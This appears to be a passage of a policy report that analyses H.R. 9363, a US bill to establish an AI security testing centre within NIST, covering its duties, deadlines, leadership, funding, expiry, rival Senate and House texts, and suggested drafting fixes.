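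The annual defense bill offers another route. Congress passed the 2020 AI law, which H.R. 9363 would amend, as part of a defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Representative Houchin of Indiana submitted an amendment to the House version under which the Pentagon would consult CAISI's head about secure data centers (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The amendment would give the center a small role but would not establish it in law.

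### The duties, clause by clause

This table covers the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and the three amendments. Each numbered or lettered paragraph that imposes a duty counts as one duty. The bill sets no consequence for failing to meet any of these duties.

| Duty or permission | Wording | Number | Result an outsider could look for | Deadline |
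|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the Center inside NIST | shall | 1 | Yes | 60 days after enactment |
| Appoint a director | shall | 1 | Yes | 3 months after enactment |
| Publish a definition of the AI systems covered | shall | 1 | Yes | 180 days after enactment |
| Report to two committees of Congress every year | shall | 1 | Yes | 90 days after the president's budget |
| Send the committees any study of moving the Center | shall | 1 | Yes | 30 days after the study |
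| Make sure the director is qualified | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Measure risks, help share information, support US leadership | shall | 3 | No | None |
| Evaluate and improve the security of AI systems | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Set up a process for voluntary testing agreements | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Evaluate American and foreign AI systems | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Support voluntary standards and assess who adopts them | shall | 2 | No | None |
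| Assess trends in AI and in its contribution to science | shall | 2 | No | None |
| Run a research program on measuring AI | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Take any other action the Director finds necessary | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Consult other agencies and outside groups | shall | 2 | No | None |
| Include the Director in White House work on AI policy | shall | 1 | No | None |
| Avoid duplicating NIST's other work and follow its publication rules | shall | 2 | No | None |
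| Publish evaluations | may | 1 | No | None |
| Appoint staff, with special terms for up to 15 experts | may | 2 | No | None |
| Study moving the Center, advise the White House directly, work with foreign institutes | may | 3 | No | None |

Five of the 23 duties have both a deadline and a visible result, and the other 18 have neither. Someone else could count a little differently because, for example, the three general activities overlap with the Director's more specific duties, and companies would know whether a process for testing agreements existed even if the public did not. The annual report has to touch on some of the 18, since it must describe the Center's consultations with other agencies and compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. But the report goes to two committees, and nobody has to publish it.

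The duty to evaluate AI systems matters most, but it is loosely drafted. The Director must evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, but the bill sets no minimum number. The Director "may" publish the results, as he or she "determines appropriate". One unpublished evaluation each of an American and a Chinese system would arguably satisfy the text.

The committee made this problem slightly worse. As drafted for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) required the Director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices that the Center helped to develop. The committee's substitute dropped that duty and directed the Director to put the Center's publications through NIST's internal review. The substitute also improved the bill by directing the Center to support activities toward continued American leadership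 in AI, rather than to "ensure" that leadership, which no office can do.

The three amendments added subjects but no documents or dates. One covers standards for testing AI agents, which a charter that mentions only models would leave out. Another covers explainability, or how well people can understand why a system produced its output. The third, Representative Whitesides's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), adds AI systems' own research on AI to the risks covered by voluntary testing, but only "as considered practicable and appropriate".

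### Where to expect delivery, delay or silence

The Commerce Department should have no trouble setting up the Center in 60 days, because CAISI already exists and the secretary could probably comply with a short order renaming it. But the bill does not mention CAISI or tell the secretary to transfer its staff, funds and agreements, so a secretary who wanted a different kind of center could build a new one and still meet the deadline.

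Appointing a director within three months is also feasible, though CAISI's turnover in 2026 shows that keeping one is harder. The secretary would meet the deadline even if the director left four days later, as Collin Burns did. The bill has no rules on who would then take over or how soon the secretary must find a replacement.

Defining a "covered artificial intelligence system" is the task most likely to miss its deadline. The Director must do it within 180 days of enactment, but the secretary has three months to appoint the Director. A Director appointed on the last permitted day would have about 90 days to write the definition and coordinate with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA. The committee added the coordination requirement to the introduced bill without allowing more time.

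A definition is shorter than a guidance document, and the bill requires no public comment period, so an established office could finish one in six months. But the definition would determine which companies the Center deals with, and each of the agencies involved could delay it. The European Commission missed its deadline for a similar task, explaining which AI systems count as high-risk.

Delaying the definition of "covered" systems would matter more than delaying an ordinary document. Several duties apply only to those systems, and the voluntary agreements are for companies able to develop or evaluate them, so it would be unclear what these clauses apply to until the definition appears. The Director could still evaluate "any relevant" AI system in the meantime. Testing would not have to stop, because CAISI's current agreements with developers do not depend on the bill.

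The Center would probably produce its annual report, though perhaps late and with little detail. The first report, for fiscal year 2027, is due 90 days after the president submits that year's budget. That fiscal year began in October 2026, so the deadline would have passed before the Center existed.

For the other 18 duties, the evidence suggests that the center is more likely to do the work without reporting it than to refuse to do it. CAISI already does much of this work, and a body whose staff want to do a task needs little legal pressure. But if the center published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was doing the work, the same difficulty that Lawrence and colleagues had with earlier federal AI requirements. CAISI has already stopped publishing its reports on AI systems once, and the bill would leave the next director free to do the same. At the Interior Department, laws that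 only permitted a rule led to one far less often than laws that required it. That comparison overstates the risk here because publishing a finished evaluation is much easier than writing a rule, but a center that needs companies' goodwill has its own reason not to publish.

The confidentiality clause bars the Center from publishing information that a company "shared with or provided" to it unless the company agrees. The Center's own test results are not obviously covered, but a developer could argue that they are, since the testers could not have obtained them without the developer's model. A cautious Director would ask permission, which in practice would let the company decide whether the results are published.

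### Leadership, placement and hiring

The Center would stay inside NIST, within the Commerce Department. The secretary would appoint the Director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The bill requires only that the Director "has the experience and is qualified" for the job, without specifying a number of years or a field of work, so a secretary could call almost any appointee qualified.

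The bill does not protect the Center's director from removal, but this matters less than it seems because *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect a director at this level. The bill also omits provisions that remain clearly lawful, such as a rule on who serves as acting director during a vacancy or a requirement that the secretary put instructions to the Center in writing.

Still, the bill would give the Center some protection. A secretary could no longer close it by memorandum, and a president who ordered agencies cut to their legal minimum would have to leave it with a list of tasks. Unlike most charters, the bill also addresses whether officials listen to the body's advice. The Director "shall be included" in any White House process on AI policy and may send advice directly to the National Security Council. That might have helped in 2026, when CAISI's testing seems to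 have had little influence on export controls for Anthropic's models. But the bill does not specify which official must include the Director, and attending a meeting does not guarantee influence over the decision.

Two of the bill's phrases look like mistakes. It assigns tasks to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", but the real title ends in "Standards and Technology". A court would probably overlook that error. The second mistake could do more harm. The bill lets the secretary hire technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, which would help the Center compete for testers. But it caps appointments "under this subsection" at 15, and the same subsection contains the power to appoint all the Center's other staff. Read literally, the cap would limit the whole Center to 15 hires. The drafters almost certainly meant to cap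 only the experts, and writing "paragraph" instead of "subsection" would have made that clear.

### Money and the expiry date

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, and by Transformer's estimate a loan raised the total to about $15 million. If the earlier estimate for a testing program is about right, with $12.5 million in fixed costs and $0.8 million per report, then $20 million would pay for

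(20 − 12.5) / 0.8 = 9.4,

or nine full reports a year, with nothing left for the bill's other duties. The figure also stays flat for six years, and appropriators could provide less.

The whole section expires five years after enactment. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the Center's statute would expire in December 2031, about nine months before the last authorized year of funding ends. The bill schedules no review before that date, whereas Texas agencies that face a threat of closure are also reviewed.

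Expiry would probably not close the Center, because the executive branch ran it for years without a statute and could do so again. But the Center would lose its special hiring power and might lose the protection for companies' information. The bill protects that information through a Freedom of Information Act exemption for records that other statutes make confidential. If the Center's statute expired, that exemption might no longer apply, though a separate one for trade secrets would still cover some of the material. Companies might therefore share less as 2031 approached, and a few opponents could use the renewal as leverage, as one senator has done with the law on sharing cyber threats.

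### Two rival texts

A Senate bill and a broader House draft would also write the center into law. Senators Young and Cantwell introduced the Senate bill, S. 3952, in February 2026. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would name the center the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focus it more on standards than on testing.

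| Point | House bill (H.R. 9363) | Senate bill (S. 3952) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to set up the center | 60 days | 90 days |
| Head | A director whom the secretary appoints | NIST's director, with no separate post |
| Main purpose | Measuring AI risks and supporting US leadership | Helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices |
| Other early deadline | Definition of covered systems in 180 days | Consortium of outside experts in 180 days |
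| Company information | Public only if the company agrees | Open only to the company and the center, except in aggregated form |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | None in the section that creates the center |

The Senate bill lists 17 functions for the center. An outsider could check whether the center had done some of them, such as producing a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents and meeting with industry and agencies every six months. Others have little to do with testing, such as listing occupations that need AI training and studying weaknesses in the supply of computer chips. A small staff could not do all 17 well, so managers would choose among them. The center's evaluations of AI systems would rely on public or voluntarily supplied information, and none of the 17 functions requires it to publish an evaluation of a particular model. One annual report to Congress has to summarize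 what members of the consortium contributed, although the center's own results matter more.

The Senate text is also stricter on secrecy. The company decides what is confidential, and only the company and the center may see it, so the center apparently could not show it to another agency. Under the House bill, other agencies could see a company's information, but no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. That rule might reassure developers, but it could also prevent a regulator from using the Center's information to fix a serious danger.

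The other text is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). FedScoop reported that it authorizes $100 million a year for the center for fiscal years 2027 through 2029. The $300 million total is five times the amount under H.R. 9363. The center would have similar tasks, which are writing voluntary guidelines, evaluating AI systems and monitoring progress in AI.

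The draft that includes this money is much more contentious than H.R. 9363. It would also block many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so opponents of that step have a reason to oppose the whole text. H.R. 9363 offers a fifth of the money but would not block state AI laws.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the draft's rules for the largest developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language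 in FRONTIER Act*. In mid-September some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) described legislation as stalled. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

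### The argument over voluntary standards and modest sums

Supporters want a center that companies will work with. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* praises the bill for strengthening voluntary collaboration and preserving NIST's non-regulatory role. This reasoning makes some sense, since developers would probably show fewer unreleased models to an office that could fine them.

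Their case for $20 million is mostly tactical. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, told colleagues he favored a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. A higher figure might still have helped, since appropriators often treat the authorized sum as a guide.

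Critics object that voluntary testing lets companies control what the public learns. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. H.R. 9363 would add a government tester, but a developer could decline testing and nobody would have to report the refusal. A safety group complained more broadly that the Great American AI Act draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

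The evidence favors the bill's supporters more on legal powers than on money. Britain's institute does well without legal powers, but it has a much larger budget and the backing of ministers, and the House bill provides little of either. A center without legal powers gets access by being useful to developers, which takes skilled testers and computing power. Critics who want compulsion could get it from a separate law like the FRONTIER Act, leaving the Center as a tester that companies have less reason to fear.

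### Changes of wording that would help

Most of the bill's weaknesses need only a sentence or two to fix.

| In the bill | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| The Director "may" publish evaluations | The Director shall publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days after finishing it, omitting details that would help an attacker |
| No minimum number of evaluations | At least eight systems a year, or fewer in proportion if Congress provides less than the authorized sum |
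| Confidentiality of information from companies | Add that the Center's own test results are not information from a company |
| Definition due 180 days after enactment | Due 180 days after the Director's appointment, and no later than 12 months after enactment |
| No more than 15 appointments "under this subsection" | "Under this paragraph", or no cap |
| Annual report to two committees | Also publish it, with lists of evaluations finished, models that companies withheld and duties not done |
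| Expiry after five years, with no review | A GAO review in the fourth year, after which the Center continues unless Congress closes it |

The first and third changes could discourage developers from offering their models, since the government would publish a summary and the Center can't require them to take part. Britain's institute shares many of its findings privately, which may be one reason companies cooperate. The published list of withheld models would encourage cooperation, because refusals would also become public. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. If Congress feared losing access, it could let the Center delay a summary until the company had released the model or fixed the flaw, for up to perhaps six months.

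Changing the verb in the publication provision would probably help more than any of the other edits. Outsiders could then check whether the Center had done its main task, and the people who hold it to account would have published work to read.

### A checklist for other charters

These questions apply to a regulator as well as to a testing institute.

1. Which duties name the officer who must act, the document to produce and the place to publish it?
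2. Does each deadline leave enough time once the leader is in post and any other agencies involved have agreed?
3. Who would notice a missed deadline, and what could they do about it?
4. Who can dismiss the leader, and who runs the body while the post is vacant?
5. Can a minister, or a company under examination, stop the body from publishing its findings?
6. If the body needs a company's consent to do its work, does the public learn of refusals?
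7. Would the money and the permitted number of staff cover the listed duties at realistic prices?
8. What exactly lapses on any expiry date, and does an independent review come first?
9. Does any official have to consider the body's findings before making a decision?
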